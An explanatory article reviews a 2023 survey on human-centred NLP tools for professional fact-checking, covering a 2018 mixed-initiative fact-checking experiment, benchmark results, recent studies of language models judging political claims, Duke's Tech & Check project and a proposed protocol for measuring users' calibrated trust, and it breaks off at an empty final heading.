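# Matt Lease and Anubrata Das on Human-Centered Language Technology for Fact-Checking

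## Automated fact-checking and the 2018 experiment that preceded the survey

Automated fact-checking uses computers to help establish whether public claims are true. Most research on it belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that builds systems to analyse and produce human language. Professional fact-checkers, the journalists and researchers who investigate public claims and publish a verdict with the evidence, still do much of the work by hand. A single claim can take them several hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). In *The State of Human-Centered NLP Technology for Fact-Checking* (*Information Processing & Management*, 2023), Anubrata Das, Houjiang Liu, Venelin Kovatchev and Matthew Lease reviewed what NLP had to offer and complained that researchers had largely neglected fact-checkers'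 needs.

All four authors worked at the School of Information of the University of Texas at Austin. Lease is a professor there, and Das did his doctorate under him and Jessy Li. The Knight Foundation, the Micron Foundation, the technology company Wipro and Good Systems helped fund the research. Good Systems is a university programme on responsible AI that Lease co-founded and helps lead, according to UT Austin's profile *Matthew Lease*. Five years before the survey, Lease and six other researchers built a fact-checking tool and tested whether it improved people's judgement. Das, Liu and Kovatchev did not take part in that experiment, but the survey draws on it.

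### How a professional checks a claim

At the end of February 2015, a rumour spread that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension from the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit, after failing a drug test. Lease and his co-authors later used this claim in their experiment. It is also a useful example of what fact-checking involves.

The survey bases its outline of the human workflow on Graves, who observed a national fact-checking organisation from the inside for *Anatomy of a fact check* (2017). A fact-checker chooses a claim, traces it, consults experts and publishes the result. To choose a claim, the checker judges its checkworthiness, which is how much it deserves checking given public interest, possible harm and the checker's own priorities. The Woods rumour, for example, concerned a very famous athlete and could damage his reputation. Before going further, a checker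 would probably look for an existing fact-check. One interviewee in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023) described this as the first step.

The rumour was traced to a radio station in Lansing, Michigan. In *Tour, agent*, Harig (2015) reported for the sports broadcaster ESPN that Dan Olsen, a golfer who had last played on the tour in 2011, had told the station about the suspension in an interview. Olsen attributed the story to a tour player whom he refused to name and could not say he fully believed. Three days after the interview, he retracted everything.

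The tour and Woods's agent both denied the story, but neither was disinterested, so a checker also had to consider the tour's rules. The tour had said that it must announce any suspension for performance-enhancing drugs, and the only two players to break its drug-testing rules had each been banned for a year, so a secret one-month suspension was inconsistent with both its rules and its past penalties. However, the tour's policy was to keep penalties for recreational drugs private, so the lack of an announcement could not disprove the story. A checker has to ask whether all this evidence is consistent, which is close to Graves's finding that verification relies on "factual coherence" more than on a direct match between a claim and the world.

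Fact-checkers differ on when to consult experts. One fact-checker in *Some Observations* would write up a claim about poverty statistics from the figures alone but speak to experts about broader claims. A mainstream news organisation in the same study consulted experts by default to protect its reputation for impartiality. Four experts from leading fact-checking organisations gave interviews for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), a study of large language models (models trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise and write). They wanted a fact-checking article to explain why the claim was worth checking and where it was spreading, and to let readers verify everything from the listed sources.

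### The automated pipeline

Das and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into four stages. They follow Guo and colleagues, who use three stages and treat the verdict and its justification as two parts of the last stage.

The first stage is claim detection and prioritisation. A system monitors news or social media for statements of fact, sets aside opinions, and ranks what remains by checkworthiness. The Woods rumour would count as a statement of fact, unlike the survey's example of an opinion, "reggae is the most soulful genre of music". It is harder to tell at this stage whether anyone can verify the rumour, because nobody has yet looked for evidence. The stage also includes claim matching, which is finding out whether a claim has already been fact-checked.

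In evidence retrieval, the system looks for documents or data that bear on whether the claim is true. For the Woods claim, a search might return some stories that repeated Olsen's remarks and others that reported the denials. The system then has to estimate each document's stance, meaning whether it supports the claim, denies it or does neither.

Veracity prediction uses this evidence to judge whether the claim is true. Some systems choose between true and false, while others copy the graded scales of fact-checking websites or add a label for insufficient evidence. Guo and colleagues often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted", because many systems never assess the evidence itself. A verdict can also leave out a lot, as in their example of Donald Trump's 2020 claim that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact,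 an American fact-checking organisation, rated this false, but its figure of 916,000 jobs gained under Obama depends on counting from the start of the recovery from the Great Recession.

The last stage is explanation. A system can point to the passages behind its verdict, lay out its reasoning steps, summarise the evidence, or show similar cases that people have already labelled.

Much of Harig's evidence in the Woods investigation consisted of statements that Olsen, the tour and the agent made in response to the rumour. A retrieval system like the one in this pipeline can find such statements only after somebody has obtained and published them.

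### The tool that Lease and his colleagues built

Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues presented their fact-checking tool in *Believe it or not* at UIST, a conference on user interfaces, in October 2018. They argued that earlier researchers had pursued predictive accuracy and had hardly asked how people would use the predictions. Their tool was "mixed-initiative", meaning that a person and an AI system divide the task so that they do better together. They wanted users to be able to see how the tool reached its verdict, add their own knowledge, and know how uncertain the verdict was.

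The training data came from Emergent, a rumour-tracking project that the journalist Craig Silverman ran with Columbia University's Tow Center and described in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (2015). In *Emergent*, Ferreira and Vlachos turned the project's records into a dataset of 300 claims and 2,595 articles about them. Journalists had judged each claim true, false or unverified. For each article, they had written a summary headline and recorded whether the article supported the claim, denied it or merely repeated it. Only 15.2% of the articles denied the claim, while 47.7% supported it.

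Nguyen and colleagues trained two logistic regression classifiers on these data. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of an input and converts the total into a probability. The stance classifier took a claim and a headline. Its features included the words and short phrases in the headline, the grammatical structure, and how well the headline's words lined up with the claim's. The veracity classifier then used the sources and estimated stances of all the articles on a claim to estimate whether the claim was true.

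The veracity classifier's weights represented the sources' reputations. A source that had supported true claims and denied false ones in the training data received a higher weight, so its articles counted for more in the verdict. Both classifiers were right about 70% of the time on average. The researchers knew neural networks could predict well, but chose simple linear models because users could follow them and the verdict could update instantly. In a short 2020 paper, *Designing Assistive AI Technologies to Support Human Judging of Information Reliability*, Lease defended this kind of choice by asking what a rise from 85% to 87% accuracy would matter if users neither understood nor trusted the model.

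The interface showed the claim and the predicted verdict above a table of articles. Each row had a slider for the source's reputation, from low to high, and another for the article's stance, from deny to support. Users could move the stance slider if they thought the tool had misclassified a headline, or lower a newspaper's reputation if they distrusted it. The verdict updated immediately. For instance, switching a reputable source's article from "support" to "deny" usually lowered the predicted likelihood that the claim was true. Links led to the original articles and to a page with each source's record in the training data.

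### The three experiments

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received $1.25 for a task that took less than ten minutes on average. Everyone judged the same five claims, which the researchers drew at random from the part of the Emergent data they had not used to train the classifiers. The stance classifier performed very unevenly on these claims.

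| Claim | Journalists' verdict | Stance predictions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger Woods is serving a suspension after a failed drug test | False | 80% |
| Kansas City has a case of Ebola | False | 90% |
| The officer leading the Charlie Hebdo investigation killed himself | False | 30% |
| A five-year-old received an invoice for missing a birthday party | True | 0% |
| India's government fired a man who had not come to work in 24 years | True | 0% |

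Experiment 1 tested whether the predictions helped. Of its 113 participants, 58 saw only the sources and headlines for each claim, while the other 55 also saw the tool's estimates of reputation and stance. Participants rated each claim on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw the tool's overall verdict and could change their answer. The researchers measured error as the distance between a participant's answer and the right one, on a scale of 0 to 4, and fitted a regression that allowed for differences between claims and between participants.

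Before participants saw the verdict, each wrong stance prediction they were shown raised their error (coefficient 0.076, p = 0.014). Correct predictions lowered it, though the evidence was weaker (−0.053, p = 0.064). Under the default settings of the researchers' software, these coefficients are changes in log-odds. The Woods claim came with eight wrong predictions and two correct ones, which together change the log-odds by 8 × 0.076 − 2 × 0.053 ≈ 0.50 and multiply the odds of a larger error by about 1.65. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that wrong predictions did more harm than correct ones did good, but the evidence for this is weak because the coefficients differ in size by only 0.023, less than the standard error of either. The harm itself is better supported, since it persisted after participants saw the verdict (0.063, p = 0.040). The benefit of correct predictions nearly vanished at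 that point (−0.016, p = 0.523), probably because the verdict gave both groups much of the same help.

The classifier labelled many articles denying the Woods claim as support for it. Its training data contained many articles that supported a different, unrelated claim about Woods, and it had learned to associate the words "Tiger Woods" with support. That association would lead it to mislabel a headline such as Harig's "Tour, agent: Tiger Woods not banned", which a person would recognise as a denial. Both groups in the experiment could read the headlines, but the group that also saw the tool's labels made larger errors on this claim.

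This looks like excessive trust in the tool. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that workers, who were paid a flat fee per task, may instead have copied the predictions to save time, but after inspecting the data they thought only a few had. The experiment also could not show how people respond when a tool makes a true claim look doubtful, because all the wrong stance predictions in its sample were for false claims.

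In Experiment 2, 58 of the 109 participants could use sliders to adjust reputations and stances, while the other 51 saw the same interface with everything fixed. The task was a game in which participants judged each claim true or false, stated their confidence, and won or lost up to 20 points in proportion to that confidence. They learned the right answer after each claim. A player who thinks an answer has probability *p* of being right, and states confidence *c*, can expect 20*c*(2*p* − 1) points. Whenever *p* is above one half, the best move is to claim complete confidence, so points are an imperfect measure that mixes accuracy with boldness.

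Participants with sliders scored 1.7 points more per claim on average, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The range within two standard errors of that estimate is about -0.7 to 4.2 points. The advantage appeared on the three false claims, where the tool was less accurate. On the two true claims, some participants with sliders did worse than the comparison group, perhaps because they had adjusted correct predictions.

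It is also not clear that the gain came from moving the sliders. In the slider group, 79% used them on the Woods claim, 59% on the Ebola claim and roughly 45% on each of the rest. Those who used them scored no better than those who did not. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the whole slider group had learned from the Woods claim to question the tool. They may have, but the comparison group also learned the right answer to that claim, and both groups had been told in the instructions that the model was only 70% correct.

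Experiment 3, with 106 participants, compared the game with a plain version of the same task. There was no significant difference in points or in the number of extra claims people chose to judge.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim about interaction than these results support. It reports that participants who could interact with wrong predictions were often able to improve their performance, but the discussion section calls for caution because the result of Experiment 2 was not significant. Lease omitted this caution in *Fact Checking and Information Retrieval*, a two-page paper from the same year, writing that users "were able to do so and improve their own performance". Das and colleagues are more careful in the 2023 survey. They credit the experiment with showing that users could put their own knowledge into the system, and they cite it as a case of over-trust, a problem that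 helped motivate their later proposal to measure calibrated trust (accepting a tool's correct answers and overriding its wrong ones).

The experiment also provides little direct evidence about professional fact-checkers. Its participants were online workers, probably mostly in the United States or India, who spent a few minutes on five claims. The researchers had chosen the claims and supplied a fixed set of articles for each, so participants did not have to decide what to check, trace a rumour to its source or find an expert. The articles could also mislead an attentive reader. None of the articles about the Charlie Hebdo officer denied the claim, which the journalists had judged false because the reports exaggerated what had happened. One participant, apparently writing about this claim, reported following the links to verify the sources and feeling completely sure that it was true, then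 learning that the answer was false.

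## What the 2023 survey found wrong with automated fact-checking research

Das and colleagues objected mainly to how researchers had defined their tasks. They wrote that attention to fact-checkers' needs at that stage had been "largely absent", with "a few notable exceptions", of which they cited two. Preslav Nakov led a 2021 review of technology that could assist fact-checkers, and Gianluca Demartini led a 2020 proposal for a human-in-the-loop system, in which people supply labels, corrections or final decisions. Even Demartini's proposal covered only two sub-tasks, choosing claims and judging whether they are true.

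The complaint applies to most of the research, but the survey also describes tools that fact-checkers helped to shape. At the British organisation Full Fact, fact-checkers designed the categories for a claim detector, such as claims about quantities or cause and effect, to suit live checking of political news. A team at Duke University had a person sort the output of ClaimBuster, an automated claim detector, and email the most important claims to several organisations. Several of PolitiFact's published fact-checks started from those emails.

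### Problems at each stage

Das and colleagues found fault with the research on all four stages of automated fact-checking. Most researchers had worked on veracity prediction, and fewer on explanation. Claim detection had begun to attract more interest, while evidence retrieval remained the least developed stage.

Datasets for claim detection usually leave out how far a claim has spread, although fact-checkers consider this when choosing what to check. The labels can also reflect what one organisation had time to check. *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims* (Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2021) described a competition whose training data included 40 political debates and speeches. The organisers labelled a sentence checkworthy only if PolitiFact had checked it, which produced 429 checkworthy sentences and 41,604 others. PolitiFact checks only a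 few of the claims in any debate, so the organisers acknowledged that many of the 41,604 were mislabelled. They looked for missed claims by hand in the test debates, where nearly 6% of sentences were labelled checkworthy, compared with 1% in the training data.

Automated pipelines usually start by setting aside opinions, which may also fit poorly with professional practice. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) assembled 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checking organisations had already checked. They used GPT-3.5 to sort the claims by wording, and it classed 60% as expressions of opinion. The researchers reviewed 50 of these classifications and agreed with 48. A filter that discarded every claim worded as an opinion would therefore have removed more than half of the claims that fact-checkers had considered worth checking.

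Researchers often assumed that the evidence was already available, or retrieved it by pasting the claim into a search engine and keeping the top results. Das and colleagues cite the 2018 tool by Nguyen, Lease and others as an example, so the criticism covers Lease's earlier work. They also cite Hasanain and Elsayed, who found that most of the on-topic pages Google returned for a claim contained no statistics, quotations or other usable evidence.

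A fact-checker may have to decide what a claim means before searching for evidence. In 2021 the American organisation FactCheck.org examined a statement by Joe Biden about educational attainment, and the result depended on how it interpreted his terms "advanced economies" and "young people". Some NLP researchers had tried to generate sub-questions about such ambiguities automatically, but Das and colleagues knew of no working tool that helped fact-checkers with the task.

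FEVER, one of the main datasets for veracity prediction, is a partial exception to the complaint about evidence. In *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) required competitors' systems to find the evidence as well as label the claim. But the claims were artificial. Annotators wrote 185,445 of them by paraphrasing or altering facts from Wikipedia, and the evidence had to come from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. One claim was that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To verify this, a system needed two Wikipedia sentences, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving that county's rank. The system could assume both sentences were true, whereas a checker looking into the Tiger Woods rumour had to ask who was speaking and what they stood to gain.

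Models trained on artificial claims can also learn to rely on wording instead of evidence. FEVER's annotators made some of its false claims by negating true ones, so a model could learn to associate negative wording with falsehood.

The criticism of explanation systems is probably the most damaging. Two systems in the survey, one by Atanasova and co-authors and one by Kotonya and Toni, produced explanations by summarising an article that a professional fact-checker had already written about the claim. No such article exists for a new claim, which is when a fact-checker most needs help. Das and colleagues also reported that researchers usually judged explanations by their quality as text, and that few tested whether an explanation reflected the model's reasoning or helped anyone reach a better verdict.

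### What the benchmark scores counted

Researchers mostly used intrinsic evaluation, which scores one component on a dataset. A good score on one component can hide a failure in an earlier one. In the FEVER competition, the organisers' baseline system labelled 48.84% of claims correctly. When it also had to supply a complete set of evidence for any claim it labelled supported or refuted, its score fell to 27.45%. Roughly four in ten of its correct labels therefore lacked adequate evidence.

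Das and colleagues cited several benchmark scores to show that even the best models performed poorly. The journal accepted their paper on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the scores come from an earlier generation of models. Some of them also need correction or explanation.

The survey gives 0.675 as the best accuracy for FEVER in 2018. That differs from both scores Thorne and colleagues reported for the winning system, which labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and scored 64.21% on the official measure, which also required evidence. The winner used neural networks much smaller than today's large language models. Random guessing among the three labels would have labelled 33% of claims correctly. For FEVEROUS, a later competition that added tables to the evidence, the survey gives a best accuracy of 0.56.

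The survey's lowest score is 0.224, for ranking English tweets by checkworthiness at CheckThat! 2021. It is easy to misread this as 22.4% correct. The measure is average precision, which rewards a system for placing checkworthy tweets near the top of its list. If there are *R* checkworthy tweets and the *i*-th of them appears at position *r*ᵢ, then

AP = (1/*R*) × Σ (*i* / *r*ᵢ), summed from *i* = 1 to *R*.

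A perfect ranking scores 1. The competition's published results imply that only 19 of the 350 English test tweets were checkworthy, so ten tweets picked at random would include one about half the time. The winning system, which used a language model called BERTweet, put three checkworthy tweets in its top ten. That is a poor ranking, but it could still save a fact-checker some reading.

English also had the lowest top score of the five languages. The best systems scored 0.737 for Bulgarian, 0.658 for Arabic, 0.581 for Turkish and 0.537 for Spanish. The English training set was by far the smallest, with 822 tweets. The survey mentions only the Arabic and English results. The scores are not strictly comparable across languages, because average precision tends to be higher where checkworthy tweets are more common.

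Claim matching went much better in the same competition. According to Nakov and colleagues, the best system ranked the correct earlier fact-check first for 86% of English tweets. On claims from political debates, no team beat an ordinary keyword search. The survey's remark that the best models "perform poorly" on these benchmarks is too sweeping given the success with tweets, which the survey mentions elsewhere.

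In another CheckThat! task, systems had to judge news articles. The survey notes a "striking gap" between the winner, with a score of 0.83, and the runner-up, with about 0.50, and calls for tests on more datasets. According to the organisers' report, the winning team had downloaded collections of misinformation data from fact-checking sites, and the organisers had taken the test articles and their ratings from such sites too. This may explain the gap, since the winning team could already have had many of the answers.

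A later competition corrected two of the faults that Das and colleagues identified. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) used real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, and gave credit only when the verdict was right and the evidence met a quality threshold. However, teams could use a ready-made store of evidence instead of a search engine. The best of the 21 entries scored 63%. This is close to the winning FEVER score from six years earlier, but AVeriTeC used more realistic claims and drew on a wider range of sources, so comparing the two scores is a poor way to measure progress.

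### Evidence from existing tools

The survey gives less evidence about tools in use than about datasets. It cites a 2020 report by Full Fact in which some fact-checkers estimated that only about 30% of the claims flagged by Facebook's tool were checkable. Facebook may have changed the tool since then. The estimate fits the survey's wider point, since software that selects posts for being suspicious or popular may not select statements that anyone can verify.

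CoronaCheck, a search engine for statistical claims about Covid-19, compared claims with official data. It could not check whether the Delta variant caused more deaths than the Alpha variant because its database did not break deaths down by variant. Even with a better language model, someone would first have had to find or collect those figures.

### Whether fact-checkers agree with the diagnosis

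Das and colleagues did not interview fact-checkers for the survey. They base their account of what fact-checkers need on the Full Fact report, the work of Graves, interviews by Micallef and co-authors, and similar studies. They also do not say how they selected the papers they reviewed or count how many of the research teams had consulted fact-checkers, so a reader cannot tell whether "largely absent" means 70% of the literature or 95%.

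Independent interviews partly support this diagnosis. For *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022), researchers in Slovakia interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations between December 2021 and February 2022. They then surveyed 24 people from 21 organisations in 20 European countries. They concluded that research on AI assistance was often detached from fact-checkers and poorly suited to their needs. They thought this neglect helped explain why fact-checkers made little use of the tools and doubted that the whole process could be automated.

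The two groups' conclusions are not entirely independent, because Hrckova and colleagues also drew on the Full Fact report and on a 2021 review in which Nakov and colleagues complained that researchers and practitioners rarely worked together on tasks and datasets. The interviews by Hrckova's group are new evidence about fact-checkers' work, but the group's judgement about the research literature partly repeats what others had said.

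Das and colleagues regarded evidence retrieval as the most neglected stage, whereas Hrckova and colleagues pointed to the monitoring of online spaces for possible misinformation, which fact-checkers do routinely and AI researchers had covered too little. Some earlier studies, including the Full Fact report, had described this monitoring as the hardest part of the job. Both gaps can exist at once, but the topics researchers have neglected may not be the ones fact-checkers most want help with.

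### Two reasons for keeping people involved

Das and colleagues gave two reasons for supporting fact-checkers instead of replacing them. They argued that the models were too weak to work without humans for the foreseeable future, and that fact-checking requires subjective judgement and expertise. Better models could address the first reason without addressing the second.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive recent test of the first reason in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They gave 15 large language models claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire", or answer that there was not enough information. Each model first received only the claim and its source, although some could also search the web. In a second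 condition, it also received summaries of the PolitiFact articles most similar to the claim. The table gives results for seven of the models on the same 6,137 claims, with six summaries per claim in the second condition.

| Model | Accuracy without summaries | Accuracy with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 31% | 85% |
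| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 84% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Search (web search) | 77% | 92% |

The scores without summaries were very low. PolitiFact had rated 31% of the claims "false", so a program that always answered "false" would have beaten GPT-4o. The test was strict, though. Calling a "pants on fire" claim "false" counted as an error, and an answer of "not enough information" could never match PolitiFact's label. An earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite reduced the labels to true and false and found that GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time.

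In DeVerna and colleagues' second condition, every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the retrieval system found the article about the claim being tested 98% of the time. A model therefore usually had the answer and needed only to copy it, so this design cannot establish their conclusion that leading models can reach the right label when they have good information. The survey had made the same objection to explanation systems that summarised finished fact-checks.

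Web search raises a similar difficulty. GPT-4o Search scored 77% without the summaries, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested breaking news, where nobody has published a verdict yet. Their results are more informative about claim matching, which worked well, though the searches used the wording PolitiFact had recorded. A rumour that circulates in several wordings would be harder to match.

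The multilingual test by Saju and colleagues used models of a similar age or older. GPT-4o was the most accurate at 73%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. The 73% must exclude those refusals, because counting them as errors would have capped its accuracy at 57%. GPT-4o therefore classified only about 42% of all the claims correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had an accuracy of 63% but declined only 10% of the claims, so by the same calculation it classified about 56% correctly. A fact-checker might still prefer GPT-4o if it would have got the declined claims wrong.

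The newest model in these two studies dates from March 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. The studies' scores are therefore poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026, and the survey's benchmarks from 2018 and 2021 are even poorer evidence. The argument for involving humans because models are weak needs new tests, preferably on claims that no fact-checker has yet published on.

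The survey's argument that fact-checking requires judgement has held up better. The accuracy scores above measure agreement with PolitiFact, whose verdicts involve choices, such as the year from which to count manufacturing jobs under Obama. PolitiFact rates a false claim "pants on fire" if it is also ridiculous. Even with the summaries, GPT-4o Search matched PolitiFact's label for 98% of the "false" claims but only 64% of the "pants on fire" ones, partly because the retrieval system found the matching article less often for "pants on fire" claims.

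The choice of sources can also be disputed. DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with web search tended to cite reliable outlets with left-leaning audiences. They could not tell whether this came from the models, the search systems or the range of reliable material available. A fact-checking organisation that published a model's verdict would have to defend the choice of sources to readers who suspected bias, and correct the article if it was wrong. More accurate models would make corrections less frequent, but the organisation would still be responsible for what it published.

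## What the survey proposed for dividing work and measuring trust

Das and colleagues expected fact-checkers to accept more help from AI with some tasks than with others. Deciding whether a claim is true has high stakes, so a fact-checker will want to know how a tool reached its verdict. Filtering out opinions and personal experiences that nobody can verify is tedious and less important, so fact-checkers may be willing to leave it to software without asking how it works. The survey therefore recommends splitting fact-checking into "micro-tasks" and deciding what the person and the AI should do in each.

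### Dividing the work by its stakes

The harm from a tool's mistake depends on how people use its output. Das and colleagues suggest, for example, that predicting whether a claim is true could help fact-checkers choose what to check, because doubtful claims deserve the most attention. A wrong prediction used this way may waste a checker's time, but it would mislead readers if it were published as a verdict.

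Filtering out opinions may be riskier than the survey suggests, though. A fact-checker can correct a verdict that looks wrong, but never sees a claim the filter has discarded. Saju and colleagues found that many claims worth checking are worded as opinions, so moving opinions down the list would be safer than deleting them.

Das and colleagues want researchers to try using crowd workers, as well as professionals, to judge how difficult a claim is, look for information on its parts, and pick out the search results that contain evidence. They cite a study by Shabani and co-authors in which annotators answered four yes-or-no questions about each article, such as whether it had an author or contained spelling mistakes. Adding the answers to a machine-learning system raised its accuracy by 7.1%. However, the dataset was small and covered only Covid-19, and Das and colleagues warn that carefully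 made misinformation often looks like real news.

The scheme also needs a way to recognise claims that only an expert should judge. According to the survey, Qu and co-authors found that workers' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and that the amount of disagreement among ten workers was a better signal of when to call in an expert.

### Tech & Check at Duke University

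The survey's best precedent for dividing the work is Tech & Check, a project of the Duke Reporters' Lab. From January 2018 the lab emailed national fact-checkers a daily list of claims picked out by ClaimBuster, at first without any human screening. ClaimBuster gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a fact-checker is to want to examine it. According to Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, missed a claim by Rick Santorum while reading a CNN transcript, and the email then brought it to his attention.

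Interest in the emails soon faded. Adair, Stencel and colleagues, who had helped to run the project, reported in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (2019) that fact-checkers published seven articles from the emails in the first three months but only four in the months that followed, although the list of recipients had grown. During the 2018 midterm campaign, each email contained 25 statements from CNN and 25 from Twitter. A few were usually worth checking, but many of the CNN statements came from the network's own journalists, and many of the tweets were about local issues. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Drobnic Holan, tended not to open the emails when she was busy.

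The lab tried a different approach with *The News & Observer*, a North Carolina newspaper. Cathy Clabby, a journalist at the lab, read ClaimBuster's top 50 claims each day and deleted the irrelevant ones. She sent the best to the paper's reporters with a note on why they might be worth checking, sometimes adding claims that students had found. Adair and colleagues thought this improved engagement, but they had only about seven weeks of emails as evidence and did not report how many fact-checks resulted. They also acknowledged that their staff had been in personal contact with the fact-checkers. Local claims probably also suited a local paper better.

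In September 2019 the lab extended the idea to its national list. According to Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), a student, Andrew Donohue, began picking a claim or two for a separate email called "Best of the Bot". His first choice was a statement by Joe Biden's campaign that the Obama administration had ended workplace immigration raids, which PolitiFact checked and rated "Half True". The survey's brief account suggests that a person sorted the claims before fact-checkers received them, but the national list still received the automated emails too. That probably suited Eugene Kiely, the director of FactCheck.org, who had told the lab he wanted as many claims as possible, without the clutter.

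Part of the human contribution was getting journalists' attention. A tweet by Kanye West about a Wisconsin company had already appeared in the automated emails, but the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* published a fact-check only after someone at the lab contacted the paper, according to Nieman Lab.

Tech & Check supports the survey's case for combining people and software, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule about stakes. Fact-checkers were supposed to be happy to hand over tedious tasks like finding checkable claims, but they lost interest in the automated version because it left them with too much sorting to do.

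The rule better fits another of the lab's tools, Squash, an experimental app that displayed existing fact-checks on screen during live speeches and debates. Squash could match a remark about space travel with a fact-check about the bureaucracy of building a road, and viewers would have seen the error immediately. The lab therefore built an interface called Gardener, which lets a person remove bad matches.

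### Four things to measure

The number of published fact-checks shows that journalists used the Duke emails, but not whether the emails saved them time or improved their work. To find out whether a tool helps its users, Das and colleagues propose measuring accuracy, time, users' understanding of the model, and trust.

They want researchers to measure accuracy separately for each subtask a tool supports, because fact-checkers switch between automated and manual work. They cite, for example, Miranda and co-authors, who tested a tool with journalists and recorded whether the evidence it retrieved was relevant and whether it identified the stance correctly.

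The survey gives much less attention to time. Both the preprint and the journal version by Das and colleagues list it as a measure without explaining how to record it. Their only guidance is that researchers should allow for differences between claims, since a new and difficult claim takes longer to check than one that somebody has already checked. The omission is surprising because the survey also cites practitioners' reports that a fact-check has little effect on a false story after the first few hours.

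Model understanding means being able to predict what the tool will do. Users say what label the tool would give a claim, then how that label would change if the evidence changed. With the 2018 tool, a researcher could ask what would happen to the Tiger Woods verdict if a denial replaced one of the supporting articles. Das and colleagues prefer such questions to asking people only whether they understand the tool, since someone may feel confident and still predict its labels badly.

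To measure calibrated trust, they compare the user's final answer with the tool's:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Keeps a right answer | Rejects a right answer |
| **Tool is wrong** | Overrides a wrong answer | Accepts a wrong answer |

Someone who follows the tool blindly appears only in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and someone who rejects everything appears only in the other two. An ideal user stays in the left-hand column. The survey also suggests a questionnaire with statements such as "I trust the decisions made by the tool", but the table has the advantage of recording what people do.

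The table works best when there are only two possible verdicts. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, a user could reject the tool's wrong label and choose another wrong one, but this would fall in the bottom-right cell, as if the user had accepted the tool's mistake. The table also cannot distinguish a user who relied on the tool from one who ignored it and reached the same answer.

### The study protocol and its weaknesses

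Das and colleagues outline a five-step study that compares a new tool with whatever people use already, which may be an ordinary web search.

1. Users check a set of claims with the existing tool, thinking aloud as they work.
2. They practise with the new tool on different claims, chosen at random. They can see the correct answers and the tool's performance figures, and can ask questions.
3. They check the original claims again with the new tool, still thinking aloud.
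4. They complete a survey about their trust, understanding and background, including their familiarity with technology and fact-checking.
5. They explain in an interview why they trust or distrust the tool and whether they would continue to use it.

Das and colleagues divided the claims in steps 1 and 3 equally among the tool's true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives so that users could not score well by guessing. The tool is therefore wrong about half of the claims, and its errors cover both true and false ones. This would avoid a weakness of the 2018 experiment, in which all the wrong stance predictions were for false claims.

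It also makes human judgement look more valuable than it may be in practice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool is right about 20 of 40 test claims. A user who keeps 18 of the 20 right answers and overrides 8 of the 20 wrong ones gets 26 correct, or 65%, compared with 50% for someone who accepts every answer.

Now suppose the tool is right 90% of the time in everyday work. If *a* is the tool's accuracy, *k* the share of right answers the user keeps and *o* the share of wrong answers the user overrides, then with two possible verdicts

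user's accuracy = *ak* + (1 − *a*)*o*.

At the same rates as before, the user scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%, while the tool alone scores 90%, because the user now rejects more right answers than wrong ones. The break-even point is a tool accuracy of *a* = *o*/(*o* + 1 − *k*), which is 80% in this example. If the tool is more accurate than that, the user makes the results worse.

Real users would probably override the 90% tool less often than the other one, because they would learn that it was usually right. But this creates another problem for the protocol, because users learn how reliable the tool normally is in step 2 and are then tested in step 3 on claims where it fails half the time. People who had learned the right amount of trust in step 2 could look too trusting in step 3.

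A random sample would have to be large to solve the problem. A tool that is 90% accurate would make only about four errors on 40 claims, too few to estimate how often people catch them. It would be better to keep the balanced test, report *k* and *o* separately, and calculate the result for the tool's normal accuracy. Researchers would still need to check whether the rates were similar in a larger, more realistic sample.

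Rechecking the same claims causes a different problem. By step 3 users have already thought about each claim and looked for evidence, so they may be faster and more accurate whatever tool they use. The survey itself says previously checked claims take less time. It proposes reusing the claims to account for what each person already knows, which is sensible, but researchers could achieve much the same by preparing two similar sets of claims and varying which set and which tool came first. Thinking aloud may also slow people down, so timings from this protocol would need to be interpreted with particular care.

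The accuracy measure also requires every subtask to have a correct answer. It is reasonable to assume one for claim matching, but checkworthiness depends partly on an organisation's own priorities, as the survey says elsewhere. Two editors could disagree about whether to check a claim without either being wrong. A study of claim selection might have to compare the tool's choices with those of the newsroom that would use it, and the results might not apply to another newsroom.

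Das and colleagues describe the protocol as an ideal that researchers can adapt to their time and budget. Two studies from 2026 test parts of the same idea with language models, though neither follows the full protocol.

### Whether people catch a language model's mistakes

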